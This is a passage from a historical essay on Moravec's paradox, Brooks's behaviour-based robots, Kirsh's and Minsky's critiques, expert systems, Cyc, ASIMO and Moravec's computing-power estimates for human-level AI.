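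Moravec still held the route claim, that building ever more capable robots is the best way to reach general intelligence. He had already argued in his thesis that intelligence in nature seems to follow from mobility. Plants and clams stay in one place and have no complex nervous systems. The octopus, a mobile relative of the clam, has good eyes, a large brain and enough ingenuity to pull the cork from a sealed bowl and eat the lobster inside. Its evolutionary line separated from ours before either had much of a brain. A moving animal keeps meeting unfamiliar situations, so general methods are more useful to it than specialised ones.

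This is a reasonable argument that mobility encourages intelligence in evolution, but it is weaker as advice to engineers. Many animals move about without becoming intelligent. Engineers can also expose a program to variety in other ways, for example by giving it many kinds of problems.

### Does the choice of tasks create the paradox?

Allen Newell, who had helped write the forecasts of 1957, called the same idea a myth five years before *Mind Children* appeared. In a history of disputes within AI, Newell (1983) connected it with the division around 1960 between researchers who built systems to recognise patterns and those who wrote programs to solve problems. The problem solvers thought recognition intellectually trivial, and the belief grew from this contrast that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate and that the abilities people share with animals were very hard to automate.

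Newell's history contains evidence against half of the belief, the idea that reasoning was easy, though he did not directly argue there that the belief was false. In the late 1960s, many researchers expected general theorem provers to become the core of all reasoning programs. Early work on reasoning had been easy, but within a few years it was clear that these programs could handle only trivial tasks, and real mathematics seemed as far away as ever.

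The strongest recent criticism of Moravec's paradox is that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes this point in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published by AI as Normal Technology in January 2026. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. They discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which fit the paradox by definition.

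Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, with 250 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, so that difficulty for people doesn't predict difficulty for machines. If researchers ignore all but ten of the tasks that are easy for both and all but ten of those that are hard for both, 500 of the remaining 520 (96%) fit the paradox. A forum post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, attributes the paradox to a related bias, the ease with which fitting examples come to mind.

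Narayanan's argument seems decisive against using the paradox as a general rule for predicting what machines will do next, but it weakens Moravec's original comparison much less. Computers of the 1970s played checkers well and could not cross a room like a toddler, and establishing this doesn't require a random sample of tasks. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, also defends a more modest claim, that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for AI. For example, computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but could not match people at marking each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. A weak correlation is enough to undermine the old inference that machines able to play chess and prove theorems would also be able to do everything people find easier. Only a strong negative correlation would justify the opposite prediction,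 that whatever people find hard will soon be easy for machines.

Narayanan also questions what Moravec meant by reasoning. Moravec's examples included STRIPS, Shakey's planner, which worked in a small world with completely specified rules. Such programs failed in open-ended situations because reasoning there requires common-sense knowledge. Moravec was therefore comparing reasoning under the most convenient conditions with perception in ordinary rooms. A fairer comparison would pair chess with recognising painted boxes in even light, or giving legal advice with crossing a cluttered room. The gap between reasoning and perception then shrinks but doesn't disappear, since Moravec reports that even in a simple scene, Shakey's vision program took about an hour to find a block and a ramp.

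The evolutionary explanation is the weakest part of the argument. The age of an ability does not reliably predict how hard it is to engineer. Sensitivity to light is extremely old, and a cheap electronic component provides it. Human language is recent, yet computers handled it badly throughout the period. A defender could answer that language is hard because it depends on much older knowledge of the world. But reasoning probably depends on it too, as Moravec said, so it is unclear why reasoning should be easier.

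Marvin Minsky suggested a simpler explanation in *The Society of Mind* (1986): we are least aware of what our minds do best. Programmers then mostly had to write out the steps of a task, and people can describe how they do long division but not how they recognise a face. If this was the main obstacle, programs that learned from examples should have reduced it, as they did for recognising objects in pictures around 2012.

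### Robots without a central model

Rodney Brooks had also been at Stanford, and Moravec's thesis cites his unpublished 1977 note about an onboard microprocessor for the Cart. By the mid-1980s he was at MIT and had concluded that slow computers were not the main problem with such robots. His *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) grouped the Cart with Shakey and Hilare, a robot from Toulouse. All three sensed the world, built a model of it, planned within the model and then acted. They spent most of their computing time on perception and modelling, and they worked only where almost nothing else moved. Their builders had assumed that a robot that could handle a static world could then be extended to a changing one, but nobody ever did this with any of the three.

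In 1986 Brooks published his alternative, the subsumption architecture. He divided the control program into layers, each connecting sensors to motors and producing a complete behaviour by itself. His first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers, called avoid, wander and explore.

The avoid layer used a ring of sonar range-finders. It treated every echo as a push away from the object that caused it, and the push grew rapidly as the object came nearer. If *d*ᵢ is the distance measured by sonar *i*, and **u**ᵢ is an arrow of length one pointing in that sonar's direction, the total push is

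**F** = −Σ **u**ᵢ / *d*ᵢ²

When the total was large enough, the robot turned and rolled in that direction. A separate small program halted it if something was straight ahead. With only this layer running, Allen stood still in the middle of an empty room and retreated when somebody walked up to it.

The wander layer chose a random heading about every ten seconds. It treated the heading as a pull, added it to the push from the sonars, and sent the result to the motors in place of the avoid layer's own command. Brooks called this replacement "suppression". Allen now roamed the room without hitting things.

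The explore layer looked for a distant open space and replaced the random headings with a heading towards it. Suppose this heading is due north with a strength of 1, and someone stepping up on the robot's left produces a push to the east with a strength of 0.5. The robot then veers about 27 degrees east of north. Once it has passed the person, the explore layer uses measurements from the wheels to correct for the eastward drift. The higher layer overrides the choice of destination, but the robot still avoids obstacles. Allen never needs a map with the person on it. If the explore layer breaks down, the robot can still wander, and if the wander layer fails too, it can still get out of the way.

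Brooks believed that engineers could reach human-level intelligence by continuing to add one tested layer at a time to a robot that already worked in the real world. He argued mainly from evolution. Insects appeared more than 400 million years ago and humans only in the last few million, so he concluded that reason and language must be fairly simple once a creature can perceive, move and survive. I. J. Good had made a similar argument about lizards in 1962. But the time evolution took is a poor measure of difficulty. Language may have come late because perception and movement had to come first, or because nothing favoured it earlier, and neither would make it simple to build.

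### Kirsh's reply

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Kirsh (1991) answered Brooks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, published in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence* as Brooks's case for the approach. He thought the robots were valuable and that people had underestimated how much a creature can do without thought. Putting together a jigsaw, for instance, mostly requires looking in the right place, because the shape of the gap determines whether a piece fits and a correct move never spoils a later one.

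Kirsh objected that perception can control an activity only when the information needed is there to be perceived. Otherwise, the creature has to remember or reason, which he argued requires concepts. He used "concept" to mean the ability to pick out something that different cases have in common and to combine it with other ideas in new ways. Someone who has the concept "red" understands that apples and paint can both be red, and can suppose that a car is red without seeing it.

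Kirsh listed five kinds of activity that he thought perception alone could not control. One was dealing with other agents, which often requires predicting what they will do. Another was preparing for events that are not yet in view. A third, which requires concepts, was using descriptions that don't depend on the creature's own position, as when a cook follows a new recipe or takes advice. The other two were solving problems, such as making room for a pot in a full refrigerator, and creative activities such as conversation and music.

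A robot like Allen might manage the pouring and stirring involved in making tea for guests. But someone first has to work out how many people are coming, whether there are enough cups and how to load the tray so it stays stable on the way to the parlour. The number of guests may not be visible anywhere in the kitchen.

Brooks held that most of what people do each day is routine activity rather than planning or problem solving. This may well be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the routine actions in making tea are useful only as parts of a plan. He also criticised colleagues who put a conventional reasoning program on top of a reactive robot. He thought this improved performance slightly but only postponed the point at which the reasoning program would fail.

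Brooks later replied to Kirsh by attempting something closer to a person. In 1993 his group began to build Cog, a robot with a head, arms and torso. His 1997 paper "From Earwigs to Humans" acknowledged that robots built in his style had mostly imitated insects and had handled objects very little, and it described work towards human-level abilities. By then Cog had learned to point its arm at something in its camera's view, a much simpler task than making tea. Kirsh had not shown that concepts could never emerge from layers like Allen's, but he had identified what the approach still had to produce, and it had not produced it by the end of the 1990s.

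### Expertise in one subject

Few other researchers of the period said much about general intelligence. Failed forecasts and the Lighthill report had made the subject embarrassing, and funders wanted applications. Technical work had also moved away from general programs. According to Newell, from about 1965 to 1975 many researchers tried to make programs more general by using small puzzles that were supposed to capture common sense, typically ones like working out how a monkey can reach some bananas. By 1975 researchers had moved on to larger practical problems, and the programs that did well on these relied on a lot of knowledge about a single subject.

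People called such programs expert systems. One of the best known was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford developed in the 1970s to recommend treatment for serious infections. It contained several hundred rules taken from specialists. One rule was that if an organism stains in a certain way, is round and grows in chains, there is fairly strong evidence that it is a streptococcus. MYCIN started from the question of which organism was responsible and worked backwards through the rules, prompting the doctor for test results when a rule required them. In an evaluation published in 1979, outside experts judged 65% of its recommendations for ten patients with meningitis to be acceptable. The figures for five specialists at Stanford's medical school ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%.

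None of this skill was useful outside its subject. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) gave the example of a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it has no model of people, diseases or bicycles. The part that chained rules together was reusable. MYCIN's developers removed the medical rules, called what remained EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN", and used it to build a program that interpreted tests of lung function. But they still had to get the knowledge about lungs from specialists. Expert systems were therefore a general method for producing narrow programs, and each new subject took nearly as much human effort as the one before. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, was an unusual attempt to avoid this by writing down common-sense knowledge, and its staff were still adding facts by hand at the end of the century.

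Chess programs became equally narrow in a different way. Newell reports that by the mid-1970s the successful ones examined about a million positions for each tournament move. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. It examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second, or at least 18 billion in the three minutes available for an average move. It ran on 480 chips designed for chess, which scored each position on thousands of features that its engineers had chosen and adjusted with advice from grandmasters.

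Early researchers had hoped that chess would reveal general principles of intelligence, but Deep Blue won with methods mostly specific to chess. Its chips generated only chess moves, so it could not have played draughts, a simpler game, without new hardware or a different program. It also could not handle the pieces, so one of IBM's engineers sat across from Kasparov, read each move from a screen and made it by hand.

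## 1999 to 2003: walking robots and the case that they were not intelligent

When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, one of its engineers had to move its pieces for it. Over the next five years, companies and universities showed the public several machines with nearly the opposite abilities. They could walk, chase a ball, clean a floor or meet a visitor's gaze, but none could hold a conversation. Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks, both of MIT, disagreed about how to build an intelligent machine, but neither thought anyone had built one yet.

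### A dog, a vacuum cleaner and a face

Sony began selling AIBO, a robot dog, in June 1999. The 3,000 dogs set aside for Japan sold out online in about 20 minutes, at 250,000 yen each. AIBO found its pink ball by colour, walked up to it and kicked it. If an owner patted the sensor on its head after some action, AIBO did that action more often, but patting could not teach it a new one. The software also released new behaviours on a schedule as the dog "grew up", which an owner could easily mistake for learning.

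The Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner, followed in September 2002 at about $200. iRobot, which Brooks had co-founded, made it. The first model had no camera and no map. It spiralled outwards, followed walls for a while, and otherwise drove straight until its bumper touched something, then turned and set off again. Sensors underneath kept it from falling down stairs.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the robot sweeps patches of floor at random. Once it has swept *n* times the area of the room, counting repeats, it has missed about e⁻ⁿ of the floor, which is 37% when *n* is 1, 5% when *n* is 3 and under 1% when *n* is 5. A machine with no record of where it has been can therefore clean almost the whole floor if it keeps going.

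Kismet, which Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s, was a mechanical head with large eyes and movable eyebrows, ears and lips. Brooks (2002) explains in *Flesh and Machines* that one number in its software stood for loneliness and rose until the cameras detected a human face. When the number was high, the vision program scored skin-coloured areas above brightly coloured toys, so the eyes tended to jump to a face, or to a hand if no face was in view. A high number also moved the robot's "emotional state" away from happiness, which made a frightened or angry expression more likely when something moved too close to its face.

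Even sceptics and engineers responded strongly to this sort of behaviour. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, a long-standing sceptic about AI, visited Cog, a humanoid robot in the same laboratory, and found herself competing with another visitor for its attention. The students who had programmed Kismet found it unsettling when the robot restarted and rolled its eyes right, left, up and down to calibrate them. Jim Lynch, who designed the electronics for iRobot's $100 doll My Real Baby, once went looking for a bottle because a prototype on his desk was crying for one. If an engineer can react this way to a doll whose circuits he designed, the feeling that a machine has a mind is very weak evidence that it does. Brooks wrote that nobody at the company believed the doll's emotions were real, though he left open whether a later robot's might be.

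### How ASIMO stayed upright

Honda's humanoid ASIMO was the most impressive of these machines as a piece of engineering. The company had begun research on walking robots in 1986. The simplest way to make a two-legged machine walk is to keep its centre of gravity above whichever foot is on the ground, which is stable but very slow. People instead spend part of each step falling towards where the next foot will land. According to Honda's *History of Robotics Development*, its engineers studied how people and animals walk from 1987 to 1991 and used the human measurements to write programs for this "dynamic" walking.

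The main quantity such programs control is the zero moment point. TU Delft's *The ASIMO robot* describes it in terms of forces that cancel out. It is the point on the ground about which gravity and the robot's own acceleration, taken together, have no tendency to tip the robot over. For a robot simplified to a single weight at height *h*, it lies at

*p* = *x* − (*h*/*g*) *a*

where *x* is the point directly below the weight, *a* is the weight's horizontal acceleration and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. While the robot stands on one foot, *p* has to stay within the sole of that foot. Suppose *h* is 0.6 metres, about half of ASIMO's height. If the robot accelerates forwards at 1 metre per second squared, *p* moves about 6 centimetres towards the heel. At three times that acceleration it would have to move 18 centimetres, which is probably past the heel,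 and the robot would topple backwards.

Honda's P2 prototype, shown in 1996, combined three controls to keep this point in the right place. The feet adjusted to uneven floors. If the robot still began to tip forwards, the controller accelerated the upper body forwards, which tipped the robot back, as a standing passenger tips back when a bus pulls away. This left the body too far ahead of the feet, so the controller lengthened the next step.

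ASIMO, which Honda (2000) presented in Tokyo that November, added "predicted movement control". Its software calculated where the robot's weight would need to be over the coming steps and began to move it early. This is most clearly useful at a corner. At ASIMO's top speed of 1.6 kilometres an hour, or 0.44 metres per second, a curve with a radius of half a metre requires an acceleration of about 0.4 metres per second squared towards the inside, and *p* moves about 2.4 centimetres towards the outside. A foot is narrow, so the robot has to lean inwards by a similar amount. It has to start leaning before the corner, because leaning is itself a sideways acceleration and disturbs *p* too. Honda's *Creating New Mobility* points out that people also shift their weight before they turn. Honda's previous robots had joined stored walking patterns together and had to pause briefly between walking straight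 and turning.

The software behind what Honda called "intelligent real-time flexible walking" predicted only ASIMO's own movement. It had no information about where the robot was going or why. A person supplied both from a workstation or a portable controller, which also had buttons for gestures.

### What Honda meant by "intelligence"

The word became the main selling point two years later. Honda's *Introducing a New ASIMO Featuring Intelligence Technology* (2002) described the new model as the world's first humanoid robot to show "such a broad range of intelligent capabilities". Honda planned to rent it to institutions and businesses from January 2003 for work such as reception. For each function listed in the announcement, the last column below adds a situation that a human receptionist would handle but that nothing on the list covers.

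| Honda's heading | What ASIMO could do | Outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Posture | Go to a place that someone points at, or shake an offered hand | Someone points at a wet floor as a warning |
| Gesture | Wave back when someone waves | The wave means "stop" |
| Environment | Stop for a person who steps out, and go around fixed obstacles | A chair blocks the way and only needs pushing in |
| Sound | Turn towards its name, or towards the noise of a fall | The person who fell needs help |
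| Faces | Greet about ten registered people by name | An eleventh person claims to have an appointment |
| Network | Report a visitor's arrival, lead the visitor to a set place, give news and weather | The visitor has come to the wrong building |

Few robots, if any, combined so many functions in one walking body in 2002, and Honda was candid in its list about details such as the ten faces. The claim was true in a common engineering sense of "intelligent", which covered any machine that chose its response from what its sensors detected. But nothing on the list amounts to general intelligence, and a seventh function would have made ASIMO more useful without making it generally intelligent, because each entry connects something the sensors could detect with a response that a programmer had already chosen.

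Honda later tested ASIMO as a visitor guide at Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo. Honda (2013) gave the dates as 3 July to 2 August 2013. (A copy of one newspaper report is dated July 2003, but its text mentions events of 2011.) ASIMO was to ask the audience questions, judge their reactions and decide how to explain itself, without commands from an operator.

At the demonstration for reporters, ASIMO invited people to raise their hands if they had a question. Its vision system could not distinguish raised hands from the phones people were holding up to photograph it, and the robot stopped and kept repeating "Who wants to ask Asimo a question?" It used six ceiling sensors, according to Naharnet's *Honda's Robot Museum Guide not Yet a People Person*, but had no voice recognition, so visitors had to choose written questions from a touch panel. Honda had listed waving back among ASIMO's intelligent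 capabilities eleven years earlier. Satoshi Shigemi, who led Honda's robotics work, now said that the robot could recognise a child waving but could not understand what the wave meant.

ASIMO's bad morning with the press would prove little by itself, but IEEE Spectrum's *Honda ASIMO humanoid robot gets new job at museum* also reported that most of the robot's actions were pre-programmed, and that hidden operators watched it and triggered its responses at public shows. The article suggested bringing the operators on stage, since this would be more honest and the walking was remarkable enough without the pretence.

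### Minsky's attack

Minsky had built some of the first mechanical hands with a sense of touch, so he was not hostile to robots as such. In a speech at Boston University, which *Wired* reported in May 2003, he attacked most of the field's work over the previous thirty years. He returned to the subject in an interview that August. Mind Hacks' *Minsky slams modern AI* (2005) quotes him as calling modern AI "brain dead".

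Minsky's attack was partly on expert systems, whose developers had started from scratch on every new problem because the programs never built up common-sense knowledge that later ones could use. No computer had even the common-sense knowledge of a small child. Minsky was angriest about robots. He complained that graduate students were spending years soldering and repairing small robots instead of making them smarter.

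The complaint about expert systems was already old. In the 1980s John McCarthy had called these programs "brittle" in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, because they were hard to extend and could not usually detect when a problem was beyond their limits. One of his examples was MYCIN, a medical program that would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. This would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died of diarrhoea long before then.

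Minsky had made much the same case in 1998, in Sabbatini's *Interview with Marvin Minsky*. He said that robots could build cars but could not make a bed, clean a house or look after a baby. He thought a computer housekeeper was harder to make than a computer chess player because a housekeeper has to deal with a wider range of situations. When Sabbatini asked how soon computers would have a minimum of common sense, Minsky replied, "Never, at the present rate." He knew of no more than five people working on the problem.

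The speech contained two arguments that need different evidence. The one about what robots show can be set out like this:

1. A machine with general intelligence needs a great deal of common-sense knowledge, and ways of applying it to whatever comes up.
2. No machine in 2003 had this.
3. A robot can walk, dance or clean a floor without it.
4. So a robot's success at these things is not a sign that it has general intelligence.

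The other argument is about how researchers should spend their time:

5. Building robots takes up years of a student's career, much of it in repairs.
6. The same years spent on common-sense knowledge would do more to bring general intelligence closer.
7. So fewer students should build robots.

Someone can accept that robotic skill is not evidence of general intelligence and still think that building robots is an excellent use of a student's time. Michie had defended robots against Lighthill in this way, as equipment that exposes problems in a theory of intelligence.

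The argument about evidence holds up well. Its first premise nearly follows from the definition of general intelligence, since a machine that doesn't know that spilled water spreads will fail at many unfamiliar tasks. The premise leaves open how the machine gets this knowledge and what form it takes. Few people disputed the second premise. Brooks, the most prominent robot builder of the time, said in *Beyond Computation* (2002) that no vision system could look at a table and pick out a cassette recorder or a pair of glasses, which a three-year-old can do. The Roomba established the third premise for cleaning floors, and ASIMO established it for walking.

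Minsky's own examples pose a problem for this argument. He had said that no robot could clean a house, or even fill a glass, because robots lacked common sense. Four years later, a robot with no common sense was cleaning floors. He could have answered that vacuuming is only a small part of cleaning a house, and that a housekeeper also has to decide whether the paper on the carpet is rubbish or somebody's homework. That seems right, but it means that a physical task requires common sense only when the conditions vary enough. The argument therefore applies to the robots of 2003 and what they were doing, but would not apply to a robot that could keep house for a family of strangers. Minsky would presumably have welcomed such a robot. Scientific American's *Artificial intelligence if at first you don't succeed* reports that at an MIT symposium in 2011, after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear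 plant, he asked why there were no robots to send in to fix the reactors. McNeill writes in *World’s best-loved robot flunks its first proper job* that Honda had considered sending ASIMO, but its engineers decided that it was too delicate and might trip on the rubble.

### The replies

Techdirt's *Minsky Blasts Modern AI Research* (2003) reported that the people Minsky criticized felt a little insulted but nobody seemed surprised. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, was disappointed by the speech and thought the previous fifteen years had brought great progress in learning, vision, robotics and reasoning. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon pointed to programs that found subtle patterns in huge quantities of data. He thought the open question was which line of research would lead from there to a complete intelligent agent.

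These are good answers to the charge that the field was brain dead. Banks were using programs that learned to detect credit-card fraud from past transactions, for instance, and speech recognition was improving. The answers don't affect the argument about evidence, because a fraud detector, like a Roomba, has no common sense. In 2011 the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio, introducing the panel transcribed in MIT's *Brains, Minds and Machines*, still said that systems such as Deep Blue and Google's search engine performed at human level in a narrow domain but that none was intelligent. But the area Mitchell and Russell were defending turned out to matter most, because programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data later acquired much of the common-sense knowledge that Minsky wanted.

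Martha Pollack of the University of Michigan made the same complaint as McCorduck, that once AI solves a problem, people stop regarding the solution as AI. The complaint is reasonable about the public but does not fit Minsky very well, because he kept to one standard for years. In 2010, discussing IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, he told NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* that he knew of no machine that could answer a question that depended on knowing you can pull something with a string but not push it. He refused to be impressed by Watson until IBM published how it worked.

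Brooks thought the attack might be aimed at him, since he directed the MIT laboratory that Minsky had co-founded and much of its research involved robots. He replied that work on robots was advancing computer vision and other parts of machine intelligence, which directly answers the sixth step, the claim that the same years would be better spent on common sense. History partly supports him. In *Beyond Computation* he recalled a memo from the 1960s in which Seymour Papert of MIT assigned vision to an undergraduate as a summer project. People who had never tried to make a machine see did not know that it was hard. But a robot is an expensive way to obtain pictures, and the great advance in recognising objects around 2012 came from photographs on the internet.

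### What Minsky wanted instead

Techdirt suggested that anyone unhappy with what others in a field are doing should work on it himself, and Minsky was doing that. In his February 2003 talk *Health and the human mind* (Minsky, 2003), he said that neural networks, genetic algorithms and rule-based systems were each good for some problems and hopeless for others. He wanted a machine that could recognise what kind of problem it faced and switch to a suitable way of thinking.

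*The St Thomas Common Sense Symposium* (Minsky, Singh and Sloman, 2004) describes a two-day meeting about how to build a machine with common sense. Push Singh, an MIT researcher, proposed starting with simulated children playing with blocks. A child building a tower may need to work out what will happen if the bottom block comes out, whether a green block is within reach, and whether the other child is about to help or to knock everything down. Singh said that no existing system could handle all of these questions. Some participants objected that even this small world would require hundreds of thousands or millions of pieces of knowledge. Others wanted to begin with something useful, such as a search engine, but Ben Kuipers worried that somebody would then find tricks that worked well enough and the project would make no general progress.

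The philosopher Aaron Sloman drew up a series of increasingly difficult tests. In the easiest, a person climbs a ladder that is already in place and takes a box from a high shelf. Next, the box is too far to one side, so the person has to climb down and move the ladder. Then somebody asks the climber, "Why are you climbing it?" The right answer is "To get the box." "To get to the top of the ladder" would be true but would show that something was missing. Later the ladder is too short to reach at a safe angle, and later still there are only rungs and rails to make one from. In one of the last tests the rungs are loose, and the person should refuse to climb and be able to explain why.

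Sloman's series is a much better test of general intelligence than a walking demonstration, because each stage changes the situation and requires reasons as well as actions. ASIMO could climb stairs, but it would have failed at the second stage. Nearly all of the tests are about physical work. Minsky and his colleagues planned to run them in simulation, which would have avoided soldering robots, but they still regarded the handling of objects as a good place to look for intelligence.

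### Cyc

The project that Minsky praised most was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Lenat's staff entered statements in a formal language based on logic, and programs drew conclusions from them. For example, an ordinary database would accept a shop's record of a June order from a customer who died in March. A program with the statements that death is permanent and that dead people do not buy things can deduce that one of the dates is wrong. A statement that is true in one setting may be false in another (vampires do not exist, but in fiction Dracula is one), so the staff divided the statements into contexts and tried to keep each context consistent, rather than the whole collection.

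The difficulty was the amount of knowledge a machine would need. In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules. In an interview with Discover in about 2007, Minsky put its size at a couple of million items and said it still could not give the right kind of answers to a three-year-old's questions. One of his examples was why somebody would want to stay dry when it rains. A computer may have the fact that people don't like getting wet, but people also take showers. In the same interview he guessed that a person relies on perhaps 50 million small pieces of knowledge. Cyc had taken about 23 years to reach two million items, and at that rate it would have needed about 575 years in total to reach 50 million. Cyc's items may not be quite the same as Minsky's pieces of knowledge, however, and his guesses varied. In 1998 he had thought that everything a person knows would fit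 on a 650-megabyte CD-ROM, which would allow 13 characters for each of the 50 million pieces.

Lenat worked on Cyc until he died in 2023. By then it held tens of millions of statements, and his company, Cycorp, had sold systems based on it to businesses and government agencies. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually hold enough knowledge to learn most of the rest by reading, but it never did. Minsky also complained that Lenat kept the system proprietary when he should have given copies to graduate students. Secrecy may have slowed Cyc down, but it seems unlikely to have been the main obstacle, since the company released part of its knowledge base to the public for some years.

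This record counts heavily against Minsky's advice about effort. The alternative he recommended did not produce common sense after nearly forty years of trying, though he was probably right that a few more years of soldering would not give it to robots either. Language models can now explain why nobody can push with a string, but they learned this from text using neural networks, a method Minsky thought could not support reflective thought.

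### Brooks's four explanations

Two years before Minsky's speech, Brooks described the shortcomings of robots, including his own, in *The relationship between matter and life* (Brooks, 2001), a short article in *Nature*. He wrote that AI had filled the world with useful products, from web search to the programs that assign arriving aircraft to gates, but that nobody would confuse an artificial creature with a living one for more than an instant. His own type of robot, which connected sensing to action with little in between, was more lifelike than most but still seemed less alive than he had hoped. Engineers could simulate fluids and nuclear explosions accurately, but their models of living things never worked as well as the real ones.

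*Beyond Computation* illustrates the gap he had in mind with a flatworm. If an experimenter replaces the worm's brain with another one put in back to front, the worm walks backwards a little for the first few days, then behaves normally after a few more. No robot builder would have expected a machine to survive the same treatment.

Brooks considered four explanations for the shortfall.

| Explanation | Brooks's example | His view in 2001 |
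|---|---|---|
| A few settings are wrong | Neural networks might need five layers of artificial neurons instead of the usual three | Unlikely, since somebody would have come across the right settings by now |
| The models are too simple | All the necessary parts exist, but nobody has put enough of them together | Unlikely to be true of so many aspects of biology at once |
| Computers are too slow | Deep Blue seemed to Kasparov to have a plan, though it only searched faster than its predecessors | Possible |
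| Something is missing that nobody has yet imagined | A simulation of falling objects that leaves out mass | Possible, and the subject of most of the article |

A simulation of falling objects can leave out mass and still look correct at first, because objects of different mass fall in the same way. The error appears only when two objects collide. Someone who saw only the falling would have no reason to suspect that the theory was incomplete, and a robot demonstration under easy conditions can mislead in the same way.

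Brooks distinguished two kinds of thing that might be missing, "new stuff" and new mathematics. He reported, without adopting them, the physicist Roger Penrose's proposal that quantum effects in nerve cells produce consciousness and the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that consciousness might need a new basic property of matter. He was more interested in the possibility that living things follow a principle that scientists could easily understand but had not thought of. In 2002 he called this his working hypothesis. He compared the missing principle to computation. A society that came across a computer without ever having invented one would probably have to invent the idea of computation before it could explain the machine, even though a good mathematician of the 1890s could have learned the idea in a few days. He thought that researchers on complex systems were like astronomers before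 calculus, who could describe the planets' movements but had no really good model of them.

Brooks argues that artificial creatures fall far short of living ones, that the mundane explanations for this are unlikely, and that there is therefore a good chance that a basic idea is missing. The first claim was true and is consistent with Minsky's view. The second is weak, and Brooks's own example about layers shows why.

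In 2012 a neural network with eight layers won a major contest in recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin, and by 2015 the winner had 152. The number of layers mattered a great deal, but adding layers alone in 2001 would probably have given disappointing results. The 2012 network also needed 1.2 million labelled photographs, graphics chips that did not exist in 2001 and some improvements in training. The inference that somebody would already have found the right settings is therefore wrong. If a better result needs more layers, more data and more computing at once, researchers who change one of these at a time will find little and give up. Brooks treated wrong settings, too little complexity and too little computing as separate explanations, but in vision all three seem to have been true together. An early hint came in 1998, when Yann LeCun and colleagues described a seven-layer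 network that read handwritten digits. Banks were already using networks of this kind on cheques.

Vision was also Brooks's main example of a field that might be waiting for a new mathematical principle. He wrote that no system could do much at separating objects from their background, reading facial expressions, telling living things from non-living ones or recognising objects in general. This was accurate and remained so for some time. In *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, Minsky (2008) still wrote that no program could tell a dog from a cat. By early 2014 the winning program in a public contest did so correctly about 99 times in 100, and current models can describe most of what is in a photograph of an ordinary room. Researchers achieved this mainly with a training method from the 1980s. They also invented new network designs, though none was a change on the scale of calculus. A defender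 of Brooks could say that some of these designs count as new organising principles, and Brooks did say that the missing idea might look harmless in hindsight.

His question is still open for the rest of biology. Success at labelling photographs does not explain how the flatworm recovers, and it was always doubtful that one missing idea would explain both.

Brooks was more accurate about the board game Go. He wrote that even a computer with as much processing power as the human brain would not play it well by brute-force search alone. A chess player has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 250, so looking four moves ahead means examining around 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. He concluded that researchers would have to find other methods, and they did. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. It still used search,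 but it also used neural networks to pick out moves worth considering and to estimate who was winning. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. A member of the team sat opposite Lee and placed the program's stones on the board.

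## 1999 to 2012: robots first or software first

In 2001 Rodney Brooks thought it possible that robots fell short of animals because computers were too slow. Hans Moravec was almost sure that this was the reason. He expected faster computers to make robots useful, and useful robots to develop over several decades into machines that could reason. He therefore saw robotics as a route to general intelligence, and he gave dates for it. Other researchers also wanted general intelligence but expected it to come mainly from software, with a simple body, a simulated body or no body.

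Turing recommended starting with games in 1948, but according to Brooks, even he thought that building a robot with a body was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine. Turing rejected that approach as too slow and impractical.

### The retina calculation

Moravec set out his case in 2003. He began with why robots had improved so little between the 1960s and the 1980s, when computers were becoming much cheaper. He said laboratories had bought more computers instead of faster ones. For decades a research robot had about 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second) of computing power. A mobile robot could at best replace a driver who earned about $10 an hour, and an hour on a supercomputer cost at least $500, so it made no sense to run a robot on one. In the 1990s the power available to research robots rose to 10, then 100, then 1,000 MIPS.

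To estimate how much more they needed, Moravec used the retina, the sheet of tissue at the back of the eye. It contains circuits that detect edges and movement, and it reports on about a million patches of the image roughly 10 times a second. That makes 10 million detections a second. A well-written vision program needed a few hundred instructions for a similar detection. Even at only 100 instructions each, the total is

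10,000,000 × 100 = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

The retina is about two centimetres across and a tenth of a millimetre thick, so it weighs about 0.03 grams. Moravec estimated the computing power of nervous tissue at about 50,000 MIPS per gram, which corresponds to about 160 instructions per detection. At that rate, a human brain weighing about 1,500 grams has a computing power of 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounded up to almost 100 million.

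The estimate for the brain depends on how "a few hundred" instructions per detection is read. 100 instructions give about 48 million MIPS, and 300 give about 143 million. Later in the same article Moravec put a humanlike robot at 300 million MIPS and did not explain the difference. The difference hardly affects his dates, because he believed that the computing power available for a given price was doubling every year, and at that rate it would triple in about 19 months.

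The step from the retina to the whole brain is much less certain, and Moravec himself called it a risky extrapolation. It assumes that a gram of the tissue people use for planning or conversation does about as much computing as a gram of retina. Moravec could count the instructions for detecting an edge because programmers knew how to detect edges, but he couldn't do the same for planning and conversation because in 2003 nobody had a program that did them like a person.

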